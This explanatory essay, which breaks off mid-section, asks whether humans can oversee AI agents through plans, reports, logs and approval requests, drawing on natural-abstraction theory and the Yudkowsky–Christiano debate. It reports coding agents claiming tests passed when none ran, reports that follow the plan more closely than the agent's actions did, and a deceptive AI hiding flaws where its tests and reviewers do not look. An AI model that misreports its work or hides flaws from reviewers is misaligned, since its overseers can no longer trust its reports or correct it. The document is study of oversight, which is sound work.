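# Small details with distant effects, and whether people can oversee AI through summaries

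## What it means for a small detail to matter far away

The air in an ordinary room holds roughly 10^27 molecules, but a person on the far side of the room doesn't need to know exactly where any of them are. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict whether that person feels warm and how far a balloon swells. Rearranging the molecules while keeping those two numbers fixed changes nothing across the room. In software, by contrast, one wrong character can stop machines across the world (a faulty update in July 2024 stopped millions of them), and even an accurate description of what the program is for would not reveal that character.

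That difference affects how people supervise artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It answers questions, but it also edits files, runs commands, sends messages and places orders. The people responsible for it rarely see each of those actions in full and instead read short descriptions. Whether the descriptions are good enough depends on whether the facts they leave out are like the positions of the molecules or like the wrong character in the program.

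### Details, summaries and sensitivity

A *low-level detail* is a fact about the fine state of a system, such as a bit, a character of code, a DNA letter, or a molecule's position. A *coarse summary* is a short description that keeps a few facts about a system or an action and omits the rest, such as "21 degrees" or "fixed the login bug". Many different fine states fit the same summary. For example, molecules can be arranged in many ways at the same temperature, and many edits to a program fit "fixed the login bug", including some that fix it and break something else.

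*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026), a paper on how to choose large-scale descriptions of physical systems, gives a test for when a description can safely leave out detail. Two fine-grained states count as the same if they lead to the same prediction for the quantity of interest. A description may discard distinctions that can never affect that prediction but must keep those that can. In symbols, let x be the fine-grained state, s(x) its summary and q(x) the answer to the question someone cares about. The summary is safe for that question if q(x) = q(x′) whenever s(x) = s(x′). It fails if even one pair of states has the same summary but different answers.

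Whether a small detail matters depends on the question being asked. Temperature is a safe summary for deciding whether to wear a coat but useless for tracking a particular molecule. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore require large-scale states to fit what observers can measure and also to predict their own future, so that the system's past adds nothing once the present state is known. A summary can be accurate today and still fail to predict what happens later. For example, two servers may both be "running normally" while one contains a faulty line of code that executes only on 29 February.

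*Sensitivity* is how much an outcome changes when one small input changes. With a continuous input, such as the setting of a heater, one can divide the change in the outcome by the change in the input. A character of code has no intermediate values, so one can only swap it and see what happens. The effect varies enormously within a single program. Changing a letter in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, does nothing, but changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the line that decides who may open a file may let a stranger in. An average sensitivity for the whole program would be nearly meaningless, since a few characters may account for almost all the danger.

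*Human-legible oversight* is supervision in which a person judges an AI's actions from descriptions they can read and understand. Lawmakers rely on it in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. The measures must fit the risk, but the article doesn't otherwise specify a level of detail. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) states that oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and that an audit of past logs works only if the auditor can establish from them what happened.

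### Distance, time and steps

"Far away" can mean distant in space, such as across the room or in a machine on another continent, or distant in time. A secret key generated today may protect records for twenty years, and the leap-day fault above may not cause a failure for almost four.

"Far away" can refer to space or time, but the most explanatory meaning is the number of steps between a detail and an outcome. Starlight still carries fine information about a star's chemistry after crossing trillions of kilometres of nearly empty space, while a brick wall a hand's breadth thick blocks all the light from a lamp behind it. Inside a computer, the result of a calculation may travel only half a metre to the screen, but it passes through an immense number of operations. A detail can fade, grow or pass on unchanged at each step, so what happens at the steps is a better guide to whether it affects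 the outcome than physical distance or time. Most details fade, for reasons the next section makes precise.

### Amplified details and copied details

Some small details have distant effects because something amplifies them. When a pencil is balanced on its point, a lean too slight to see determines which way it falls. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially, so long-range prediction of particulars fails. A difference that doubles at every step is about a billion times larger after thirty steps.

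But the doubling applies to every other disturbance as well. Suppose someone nudges such a system by one unit while its surroundings disturb it by a thousand. Thirty steps later, both effects are a billion times larger, and the nudge's effect is still a thousandth of the other. The nudge has made a difference, because events would have gone another way without it. But nobody looking at the outcome could pick out its effect, and the person who gave the nudge could not have known what it would do without knowing the other disturbance to within one unit or better.

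Other details reach far because something copies them exactly. In a long-distance cable, a signal weakens and distorts as it travels, and a plain amplifier strengthens the distortion along with the signal. A digital line instead uses regenerators. Each one detects whether the incoming pulse is nearer to a 0 or a 1, then sends out a clean pulse of that value. This removes any distortion too small to change the reading, so the bit continues unchanged.

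A detail is likely to survive many steps only if each step copies it very accurately. If each step loses the detail with probability p, and errors are independent, it survives n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. With a one per cent loss at each step, it has less than one chance in a hundred of surviving 500 steps. With an error rate of one in a billion, it survives a million steps 99.9 per cent of the time. Software and cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock encrypted data, are copied with this kind of accuracy. Genomes come close, because cells correct most of the mistakes they make in copying DNA.

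Some details wash out and others persist, and the two are compatible because both happen inside the same chip. The circuit keeps a bit intact by discarding a lower-level detail, the exact voltage on the wire, at every stage.

A copied detail matters only if something at the far end acts on it, as when a processor runs a line of code, a lock tests a key, or a cell builds a protein from a gene. A spelling mistake in a code comment can be copied exactly to a hundred million computers and change nothing on any of them, because processors don't run comments. Many real cases combine copying with amplification. A trading program may send a mistyped quantity to an exchange exactly as entered, and the reactions of other traders then amplify its effect.

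A copied detail arrives as written, without the noise that gets mixed into an amplified one. This difference is important for supervision because whoever chose the copied detail, by design or by mistake, gets exactly that detail at any distance.

### What an overseer of an AI agent receives

A person supervising an agent usually sees some mix of a plan, a report, a log and a request for approval. The best public measurements of plans, reports and logs come from programming, where *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares them across 5,851 working sessions of real developers.

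A plan lists what the agent intends to do before it starts work, so it cannot include what the agent decides after opening the files. In the 2,646 sessions where both a plan and a log were available, agents abandoned on average 27.7 per cent of the steps they had stated. It can also be unclear what counts as the plan. Where an agent kept a formal task list and also described its next steps in prose, the two overlapped only weakly, because the list followed the user's request and the prose followed the code. Some developers nevertheless treat the plan as a stand-in for the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports this habit among the 17 experienced developers interviewed for it in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, so the interviews show that the habit exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

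The report is the agent's closing message, and it probably contains much less than most readers suppose. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, the typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it what kinds of action the agent had taken, its answers scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. Nearly a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and in one session where the report made that claim, the log contained no test run. When the agent departed from the plan, the report also tended to match the plan more closely than the agent's actions did. A supervisor who checks the report against the plan may well find that they agree even though the agent did something else.

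These figures cover only coding agents, and 83 per cent of the sessions come from one tool. They also weight every action equally, so reading a file counts as much as deleting one. They therefore measure how much a report omits, but not how much of the omitted information anyone needed.

A true claim can leave out the decisive fact. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted changes in working programs so that they still passed every existing test but no longer did what their documentation described. In one case, a scoring program that should have required an exact match accepted answers with a similar meaning. It would be correct to report that all tests pass, but every score the program produced would mean something different.

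A log is less likely to leave things out, because the software around the agent writes it automatically, with one entry for each *tool call* (a request to read a file, run a command or use some other program). The agent has no control over the wording. But a log doesn't indicate which entries matter or why. An entry may name a script that the agent ran without showing what the script did line by line. According to Sun and colleagues, the evidence for a single consequential choice is often scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files; for instance, an agent that changes the criterion for judging an experiment can reverse the conclusion without any one entry looking odd. Agents that delegate to other agents add another gap. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who could not tell what such sub-agents were doing or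 what instructions they had.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes better logs, in which each record connects the original request, the permission, the tool call, the data it touched, the time and any validation, and the word "verified" never appears without the name of the verifier and the evidence. These changes would make a log easier to search but also longer.

An agent sends an approval request mid-task, when its next action needs consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the request include a plain-language summary of the action, a colour showing how easily the action can be undone, an expandable panel with the agent's reasons, and buttons to approve, reject or modify. Its example summary describes an email to a particular address with a report attached. The reader learns who will receive the email and that it has an attachment, but not whether a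 figure on the report's ninth page is wrong or confidential. Some people do not read even the whole request. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, about a third said they skim requests, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title.

Often the agent doesn't ask a person for approval at all. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team users of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now examines each action, allows the safe ones and blocks the risky ones. The agent goes back to asking a person only after repeated blocks or when it cannot find a safer route.

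None of these positions gives a full view. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument (a specific value the agent passes to a command), while someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They add that if the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but no longer has any control over the action.

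Omission is not bad in itself. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 1,148, about one in 310, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as wholesale deletions. A report that listed all of those and skipped thousands of routine file reads would be short, and might well be enough for someone worried about lost data. But a pattern can find a deletion command because the command's name shows the danger, and nothing similar marks an altered comparison sign inside an ordinary edit. So an overseer has to know when an omission is harmless, given what could go wrong in that domain, and what people can do when it is harmful but they can't read everything.

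## The view that summaries are enough because most details are lost

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has spent several years developing a reason to expect that omissions are usually harmless. He argues that nearly all the detail in a physical system disappears before it can affect anything far away, and that what survives is short enough to write down. He also argues that different minds will find roughly the same short summary, because what survives depends more on the world than on the mind. Together these claims make up the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

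Wentworth's 2021 progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the second claim in two. One part is that the surviving summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought and language. The other is that many kinds of learning system, including artificial ones, arrive at about the same concepts. If all of this is true, a person who reads a good summary of an AI's action misses very little that could matter elsewhere, and the AI can describe its action using concepts the person already uses.

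### Billiard balls

Wentworth's main example is an ideal billiard table, with no friction and no energy lost in collisions. The balls stand in a straight row, a distance L apart, and each has radius R. A player shoots along the row but is off by a tiny angle Δθ. By the time the moving ball reaches the next one, it is off the line by about LΔθ. The struck ball then moves off along the line joining the two centres, which are 2R apart at the moment of contact. A sideways error of LΔθ tilts that line by about LΔθ/2R, so the second ball starts with the first ball's error multiplied by L/2R. The same thing happens at every later collision, and after n of them the error is roughly

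Δθ × (L/2R)ⁿ.

With L = 0.6 m and R = 0.03 m, each collision multiplies the error by ten. Suppose the player's aim is off by one millionth of a radian, which is a millimetre over a kilometre. After five collisions the error is a tenth of a radian. The ball is then six centimetres off line, a full ball's width, by the time it reaches the next ball, and barely grazes it. After the sixth collision the error is about one radian and the prediction is useless. A player who aims ten times more precisely can predict only one more collision.

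The total energy, by contrast, doesn't change, because collisions only move energy from ball to ball. Someone who knows the total to within one per cent at the start still knows it that precisely after a thousand collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. In a gas, the equivalent quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which together determine the temperature and pressure.

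The motion destroys no information, because one could in principle run it backwards. But the large-scale outcome comes to depend on ever finer digits of the starting positions, which nobody can measure. Wentworth compares this to someone who tosses two coins in secret and reveals only that they match. The listener learns something about the pair but nothing about either coin alone.

A growing error doesn't always make a quantity useless. A reader of Wentworth's argument gave the example of a population that doubles every hour, starting from about 1,000 cells counted to within one per cent. Ten hours later the error has grown from 10 cells to 10,240, but it is still one per cent of the population, so the count is as useful as before. The billiard prediction fails because the error grows until it is as large as the whole range of possible directions.

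### The Telephone Theorem

Chaos is only one way to lose information. Wentworth's more general result is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₁ be the original state of a system, and let M₂, M₃ and so on be the layers between it and a distant observer. The layers might be shells of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer, or snapshots of a box of gas at successive moments. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

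Anything Mₙ reveals about M₁ must therefore have come through every layer in between. The amount of information about M₁ can fall or stay level from one layer to the next, but it can't rise. It also can't go below zero, so it must settle towards some limit, and near that limit each further step loses almost nothing. In the formal statement of the *Telephone Theorem* that Wentworth gives in a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, there is a function fₙ for each layer that keeps everything the layer reveals about the original, and

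fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, in the limit as n grows without bound.

Information survives indefinitely only if the layers pass it on without loss. If every layer loses a fixed share of it, eventually none is left.

Suppose each player passes on a single bit and flips it by mistake one time in a hundred. Each step multiplies the correlation between the original bit and the current one by 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, so after n steps the correlation is 0.98ⁿ. After 100 steps it is about 0.13, and guessing the original from the last player's bit is right 57 per cent of the time. After 500 steps it is about 0.00004, and the guess is barely better than a coin toss. If every player copies perfectly, the correlation stays at 1 however long the line is.

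Many imperfect copies can together substitute for one perfect copy. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a random error of typical size σ, so no single piece is a faithful copy, but the errors partly cancel in the average. After n rounds the average length is off by about σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. Information about the original length therefore survives forever, even though every cut loses some of it.

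### How an agent affects distant things

Wentworth uses the theorem to describe what agents do, in an argument he calls *optimization at a distance*. Most of what an agent wants is many steps away from its actions. Someone planning a party, for example, sends invitations days before the guests arrive. Air molecules collide with the planner's hair and skin the whole time, but none of those collisions affects the party. Wentworth therefore proposes counting only the information that reaches distant things as an agent's actions, rather than every physical contact between the agent and its surroundings.

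This suggests that an AI's effects on the distant world must all pass through a small summary, so an overseer who can read the summary misses only effects that die out nearby. But Wentworth's goal in the 2025 update of *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, is to understand abstraction well enough to find a suitable concept inside an AI and direct the AI's planning towards it.

Wentworth also likens an agent to a phased array, a set of small antennas timed so that their weak signals add up to one beam that travels a long way. Someone who judged the antennas one at a time would find each of them negligible and miss the beam. Similarly, the overseer of an agent that takes thousands of small actions needs a summary of their combined effect.

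In a separate forum discussion, one participant argued that a capable agent would often try to work through small details, because precision is more useful than raw power. Someone solving a Rubik's cube, for example, wants to move a few pieces and leave the rest alone. An agent that solves large problems by solving many smaller ones similarly needs to put a lot of information into a narrow change. The participant thought this would make capable agents somewhat safer, since they would avoid needless disruption, but conceded that it wouldn't prevent side effects that don't interfere with the agent's own task.

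Another participant replied that plans of this kind are brittle when a tiny push has to produce a very large change. The surroundings have to amplify the push repeatedly, and the agent has to predict every stage correctly. Once the effect outgrows the agent's means of control, the agent can't correct it, so a single surprise ruins the plan. An agent that wants to succeed in many possible circumstances would do better to widen its means of control, so that it can respond as events unfold. If so, that would help overseers, because an agent acquiring more machines or permissions is easier to notice than one making a barely visible push.

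The brittleness argument is convincing for plans that rely on chaos, which a later section discusses. It is much weaker for details that machines copy exactly, such as an altered comparison sign in a program. That change doesn't have to grow through a chain of events to have its effect, so it is both precise and reliable, a combination the brittleness argument doesn't cover.

### When the summary is the whole text

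Single characters in cryptographic keys, programs and genomes can have effects far away. These apparent counterexamples to Wentworth's view are consistent with the Telephone Theorem, which allows information to survive indefinitely when each step copies it perfectly. However, they show that the surviving "summary" can be long.

A reader raised this problem in the discussion of the billiard argument. People carry genes that can have almost any effect, and noise doesn't wipe those effects out, because the body keeps the genes and copies them digitally. The reader added that people also resist chaos on purpose. For example, something left outdoors soon gets moved, but its owner can take it home and lock the door. The reply was that genes are a perfectly valid abstraction, because an abstraction can describe a small part of a system, as genes do, and doesn't have to describe the whole system,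 as temperature does.

That reply defends the theory, but it gives no reason to expect summaries to be short. Temperature is a single number, but a person's genome, which leaves out nearly everything about the body's molecules, still runs to about three billion letters, and any of them might be the one that matters. A randomly chosen key has no description shorter than the key itself. Someone else in the thread asked what a system with no small abstractions would be like, and was told that all information about it would be conserved at the large scale as well as the microscopic one, and that every piece would be relevant to every prediction. Few real programs are that extreme, since most contain plenty of text that affects nothing, but they are much closer to that extreme than a gas is.

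### Most functions are sensitive

Wentworth himself later gave an argument that suggests short summaries are rarely enough. Suppose a function has a million input bits and one output bit, and a coin toss sets the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the entire function and all but 50 of the input bits is left with 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about a quadrillion, whose outputs are independent coin tosses. The share of those outputs that are 1 typically differs from half by only about 1.5 in a hundred million, so this person can do essentially no better than guess.

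Because the example picks a function at random, it applies to almost all functions with many inputs. Functions that tolerate missing information are rare and need some special structure. In a vote, for instance, a few unknown ballots seldom change the result, because each ballot adds only a little to the total. Conserved quantities such as energy are another special case. Wentworth concludes that a theory of natural concepts has to explain which functions tolerate missing information and why.

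Real programs aren't random functions, because engineers divide them into parts so that most inputs don't affect most outputs. The argument therefore doesn't show how common dangerous details are in ordinary software. Cipher designers do the opposite and build *pseudorandom* functions, whose outputs no feasible calculation can distinguish from random ones. But the argument does remove the presumption that a short summary is enough unless someone shows otherwise. Anyone who relies on a summary should be able to name the structure that makes it sufficient, such as a conservation law or an average over many small contributions.

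A gas also differs from a program in who has the details. Nobody can measure the fine digits of the molecules' positions, so an AI is as ignorant of them as its overseer. With code, the agent that wrote the file has every character, and only the person reading the summary lacks them. Wentworth's argument about chaos concerns information that no one has, so it doesn't show that summaries are enough when the agent has information its overseer lacks.

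### What the theorem leaves out

The most thorough critique of this work is *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, by the alignment researchers Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), which includes a case study of the Telephone Theorem. They point out that the function fₙ in the theorem is just P(M₁ | Mₙ), the probabilities that someone who has seen layer n would assign to the original state. The theorem then means that, far enough along the chain, one more step hardly changes what an observer can infer about the start. This is true but close to a tautology, because the information can only fall and has to level off somewhere.

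The theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. Lang, Chan and Jenner quote Wentworth, who uses the theorem to argue that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. They reply that the theorem does not imply this, because it also holds for chains that preserve all the information. They also note that no exact constraint has to hold at any finite distance, as the string example shows.

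The same critics found two other gaps. The theorem is about infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply at moderate ones. A gear's rotation speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorem also measures how much information a summary contains, but not whether anyone can use it. By this measure, encrypting a message can lose no information even if nobody could feasibly recover the message. This is a serious omission for human oversight, since a summary is only useful if someone can understand it.

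Wentworth agreed with much of this. He accepted the points about infinite distances and usable form, and said he was working on both. He also conceded that intuitions from physics had led him to treat "conserved" as if it meant "low-dimensional", and that this is arguably not true in general. He resisted the further objection that the answer depends on which variables one uses to describe the system, replying that physics is local and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. The critics remained doubtful, because physicists also describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the distances from it, which isn't a local description.

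A second reviewer, who shared Wentworth's aims, was harsher. One of Wentworth's related theorems held only for infinitely many variables, and in the reviewer's examples the infinite case wasn't the limit of the finite ones. The reviewer asked how such a result could explain a concept like "window" when the world has only finitely many windows.

The critics were also concerned that there had been so few experiments. Wentworth had planned to simulate physical systems in detail, compute what information reached distant parts, and check whether it was compact and whether people would recognise it. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that this stalled because the direct calculation is intractable for systems of any significant size. He had hoped to get round this by studying small regions, where a chaotic system looks simple, but chaos shows up only in the long loops that bring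 a system back near an earlier state. Two smaller experiments went ahead, though Wentworth hadn't written them up when the critique appeared. According to his brief account, which Lang, Chan and Jenner quote, an attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically failed, and another on an image-generating network worked quite well. He replied to the complaint that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to produce a defensible proof. That may be a sensible way to do research, but it gives other people little reason to rely on the hypothesis when deciding how to supervise an AI.

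### A theorem for finite cases

Some of the mathematics has since improved. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden quantities. They ask when Alice can be certain that her hidden quantity is a function of Bob's, whatever model Bob has.

Their answer requires the hidden quantity to meet two conditions. The first, *mediation*, is that once someone knows the hidden quantity, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. The second, *redundancy*, is that someone can work out the hidden quantity from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Someone can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those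 in another. A quantity that meets both conditions is called a *natural latent*.

Bob's quantity also has to mediate, so it must contain anything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can work out her quantity from either variable, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's quantity must therefore determine it. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden quantity, and Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, this result applies to finitely many variables, and it still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately, with an explicit bound on the error. The complaint about infinities therefore does not apply in this setting.

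Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents is less useful to an overseer than it might seem. They state that natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also assumes that both parties already make the same predictions, but a person supervising a capable AI often can't predict what its code will do, which is much of the reason for supervising it.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the shared quantity can be, either. If a million computers run the same faulty program, anyone could read the program off any one of them, and it accounts for most of what the machines have in common. The natural latent across the machines is therefore roughly the entire program, including the wrong character. Within a single copy, though, that character appears in one place and nothing elsewhere determines it, so a summary of what the program's parts have in common would leave it out.

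Wentworth's 2025 update of *The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold but lists what is still missing. The theory identifies which information has to travel, but it offers little on how to represent that information or on the laws that connect one high-level quantity to another. Wentworth also asks why so many high-level descriptions, from circuit diagrams to charts of software dependencies, consist of boxes joined by lines.

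A comment under the post suggests that people draw diagrams only of simple things because human minds can't follow many interacting causes at once. No chart explains why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If the comment is right, good short summaries seem common partly because textbooks leave out the questions that don't have one.

### Do different minds find the same summary?

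The claim that different minds converge has been tested more, mostly by researchers outside Wentworth's project. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence.

Two years later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measurements give large networks inflated similarity scores. A network that describes each input with more numbers looks more similar to others by chance alone. A network with more layers does too, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer went with their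 own captions, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The items most alike in an image network still tended to be most alike in a text network, but the distances between items did not tend to match.

Others have disputed what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the pattern of relations between items converges, at both small and large scales, but not the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then found that 88 per cent of the shared links in the large-scale measure connected items to their nearest neighbours, so that measure mostly repeated the small-scale one. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend when applied to the best match across layers. When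 they compared the middle or last layers of language models directly, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction. They regard large-scale convergence as an open question. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue more broadly against the idea that all sufficiently capable systems, including brains, arrive at universal representations.

There is decent evidence that networks agree about rough similarity, but much less that they share a detailed picture of the world. Agreement also depends on how fine the comparison is. In earlier work that Shi and colleagues re-examined, two networks' lists of nearest neighbours overlapped less as researchers added items to the test. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale, because the ten nearest items are closer together in a larger collection, so matching lists require agreement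 about finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew along with the collection, the overlap stayed close to stable. Two networks may both recognise a piece of code as a login check without both detecting that one of its comparisons is wrong.

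## The view that people cannot check such actions, and the reply that checking is a matter of cost

A summary can mislead by leaving out the fact that matters. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, argues that people could read an AI's entire output and still not know what it would do. *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from AI that is smarter than people, published on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded.

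According to point 28, an AI that is better than people in some field searches options they would never consider, and they can't see all the consequences of what it chooses. Point 29 is that the real effects of an AI's output depend on how the world responds, which nobody fully understands, so people can't tell whether those effects will be good by inspecting the output. According to point 30, people want the AI's plan because it has worked out something they don't know, and they would need that knowledge to predict the plan's results.

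Point 36 illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who received the complete design could see every pipe and valve but would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics that nobody had yet discovered. A liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates and releases it when a pump compresses the vapour back into liquid. Yudkowsky's concern here is the human mind, which people also understand poorly. An AI might influence its supervisors by a method that would make no sense to them even if they watched it at work.

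The example shows that people can't always predict effects from a design, but they may still be able to test the result. The thirteenth-century owner of a working machine could switch it on and feel the cold. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with outputs that people can't test safely. He calls them *pivotal acts*, meaning single uses of AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If one goes wrong, nobody gets a second attempt. He claims there is no pivotal output that people could check and then use safely. He also claims that if people can fully understand an AI's plans in a field in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

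That last claim is too broad if it covers every kind of output. A person who could never find the two prime factors of a very large number can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, without knowing how the AI found them.

### Which premises apply to ordinary actions

Most actions by today's agents are far smaller than a pivotal act, so it helps to check whether each premise still applies to them. The two premises about deception come from points 31 and 35 of the same essay.

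1. The AI considers options that people don't think of. (This concerns human knowledge.)
2. The output relies on facts that people don't know. (Human knowledge.)
3. The output takes effect through a system too large and too poorly understood for anyone to trace. (The domain.)
4. Nobody can try the output safely first or undo it afterwards. (The domain.)
5. The AI may choose its outputs to mislead the people who check them. (A deceptive author.)
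6. A second AI that checks the first may side with it. (A deceptive author.)

Premises 1 to 4 can hold even if the AI is completely honest. An honest AI can still make a mistake that its supervisors don't understand, but it has no reason to put the mistake where they won't look, so tests and spot checks catch many honest errors. A deceptive AI can study the tests and put a flaw where they don't cover it, and then passing the tests is little evidence that the work is sound.

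Premises 1 and 2 can also change as people learn. A tutor could teach a clever thirteenth-century engineer enough physics to understand the air conditioner, though it might take months. Teaching would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, since the AI could then explain itself in concepts people already have. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to that hypothesis.

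### Oversight as a budget problem

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if people could understand an action after months of study, the obstacle is the time required. *Scalable oversight* means methods that let people supervise more AI work, or harder work, than they could check unaided. Shlegeris expects the more important problem to be that AIs take too many actions for people to study them all, even though people could eventually understand any one of them. He notes that people often picture scalable oversight instead as a way to judge actions too subtle for any human to understand.

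A person can understand an action, in the sense used here, without knowing the best alternative. In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI submits a code change. To understand it, the reviewer has to know what the change was for, read the relevant code and tests, and judge how good the change is and whether it does harm.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs ten minutes to judge each one properly. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, they can judge 36 actions, so the company needs 278 reviewers. If it has only five, they can either review 180 actions a day properly (1.8 per cent of the total) or glance at all 10,000 for about eleven seconds each.

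If one action on one day is harmful and the reviewers choose at random, they have a 1.8 per cent chance of opening it. If the agents instead take one harmful action every day, the reviewers will first open one after 56 days on average. That delay might be tolerable for badly formatted invoices but not for leaked keys.

Sorting helps a lot when the danger is easy to recognise. In the coding sessions described earlier, about one action in 310 matched a pattern for irreversible commands. At that rate the invented company would have about 32 such actions a day, and one reviewer could check them all in under six hours. But if a flaw were hidden so well that finding it took 50 hours instead of ten minutes, the five reviewers could check only three actions in a five-day week, and they would first need to know which three to check.

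Shlegeris distinguishes this shortage of *throughput*, where the money buys too few judgments, from *latency*, where judgments arrive too late. An agent that takes 20 seconds over each action and then waits ten minutes for approval would spend 97 per cent of its time waiting. Late judgments also make training less effective when the AI learns from them as it works.

He concedes that some arbitrarily subtle actions would be effectively impossible to check, because checking them would cost more than an entire AI project. But he thinks much of the risk comes from early systems that are only somewhat smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of these would stay hidden if a company spent its whole budget examining it, but quite plausible that it would get past the few minutes of checking actually available. He adds that if larger models learn more from each human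 judgment, a company could in future pay for fewer judgments and make each far more careful.

Checking is a matter of cost for most of what agents do now, but whoever writes a deceptive change can make it more expensive to check by hiding the flaw better. Paying for more hours of review only helps if the reviewer has some idea what to look for.

### Whether checking is cheaper than making

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the idea of training AI on human feedback, disputes the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's most important proposals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he calls it probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in virtually every domain of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Elsewhere, he has said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important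 new idea without being able to produce one, and that someone who couldn't build a graphics chip can run programs on one to see whether it works.

Wentworth strongly disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He believes most things in his house have flaws that he never noticed but that would have been worth fixing. Manufacturers don't fix them because buyers don't know what to look at. He thinks delegating work to an AI has the same weakness, since the person who receives the work doesn't know which parts need attention.

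His favourite case is also an air conditioner. A portable model with a single hose takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. Warm air then leaks in from outside to replace it. Buyers gave one such model an average of 4.7 stars out of 5. The official American efficiency rating doesn't help them much because, as Wentworth reports in *Preregistration*, 80 per cent of its weight goes to conditions in which it is only 1.6 °C warmer outdoors than indoors. Christiano disputed how serious the flaw was. The two men built rival models of it, couldn't agree, and ended up discussing an experiment. Two careful people couldn't settle the quality of a household appliance by reasoning about its design, which is some evidence for Wentworth's view.

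A commenter under Wentworth's post replied that buyers still do far better than they would by building their own appliances. That is true, and it shows that the two sides are using different standards. Delegation can be worthwhile even if nearly every product has modest faults. An air conditioner that loses a third of its efficiency still cools the room, but a login check with one wrong comparison may let everyone in. The person accepting the login check therefore needs to know that it has no such fault, which is much harder to establish than its usefulness.

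Checking also becomes harder when someone else has chosen the method. A programmer can stick to techniques they understand, but a reviewer has to understand whatever the author used. Experts can miss even honest errors for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and another mathematician found the flaw only eleven years later.

Christiano answers the worry about deception by arguing that a convincing fake is hard to produce. Making a chip that passes every test but is secretly useless, he says, is harder than making a useful chip, and recognising a good argument that the chip is useless is easier than designing the fake. This seems right for a chip that has to do its job in front of the buyer. It is less convincing for a program that does its job perfectly and has one extra behaviour, because the author needs to hide only that behaviour. The answer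 also depends on somebody producing a good argument that exposes the fake.

### Supervisors that learn what the AI learns

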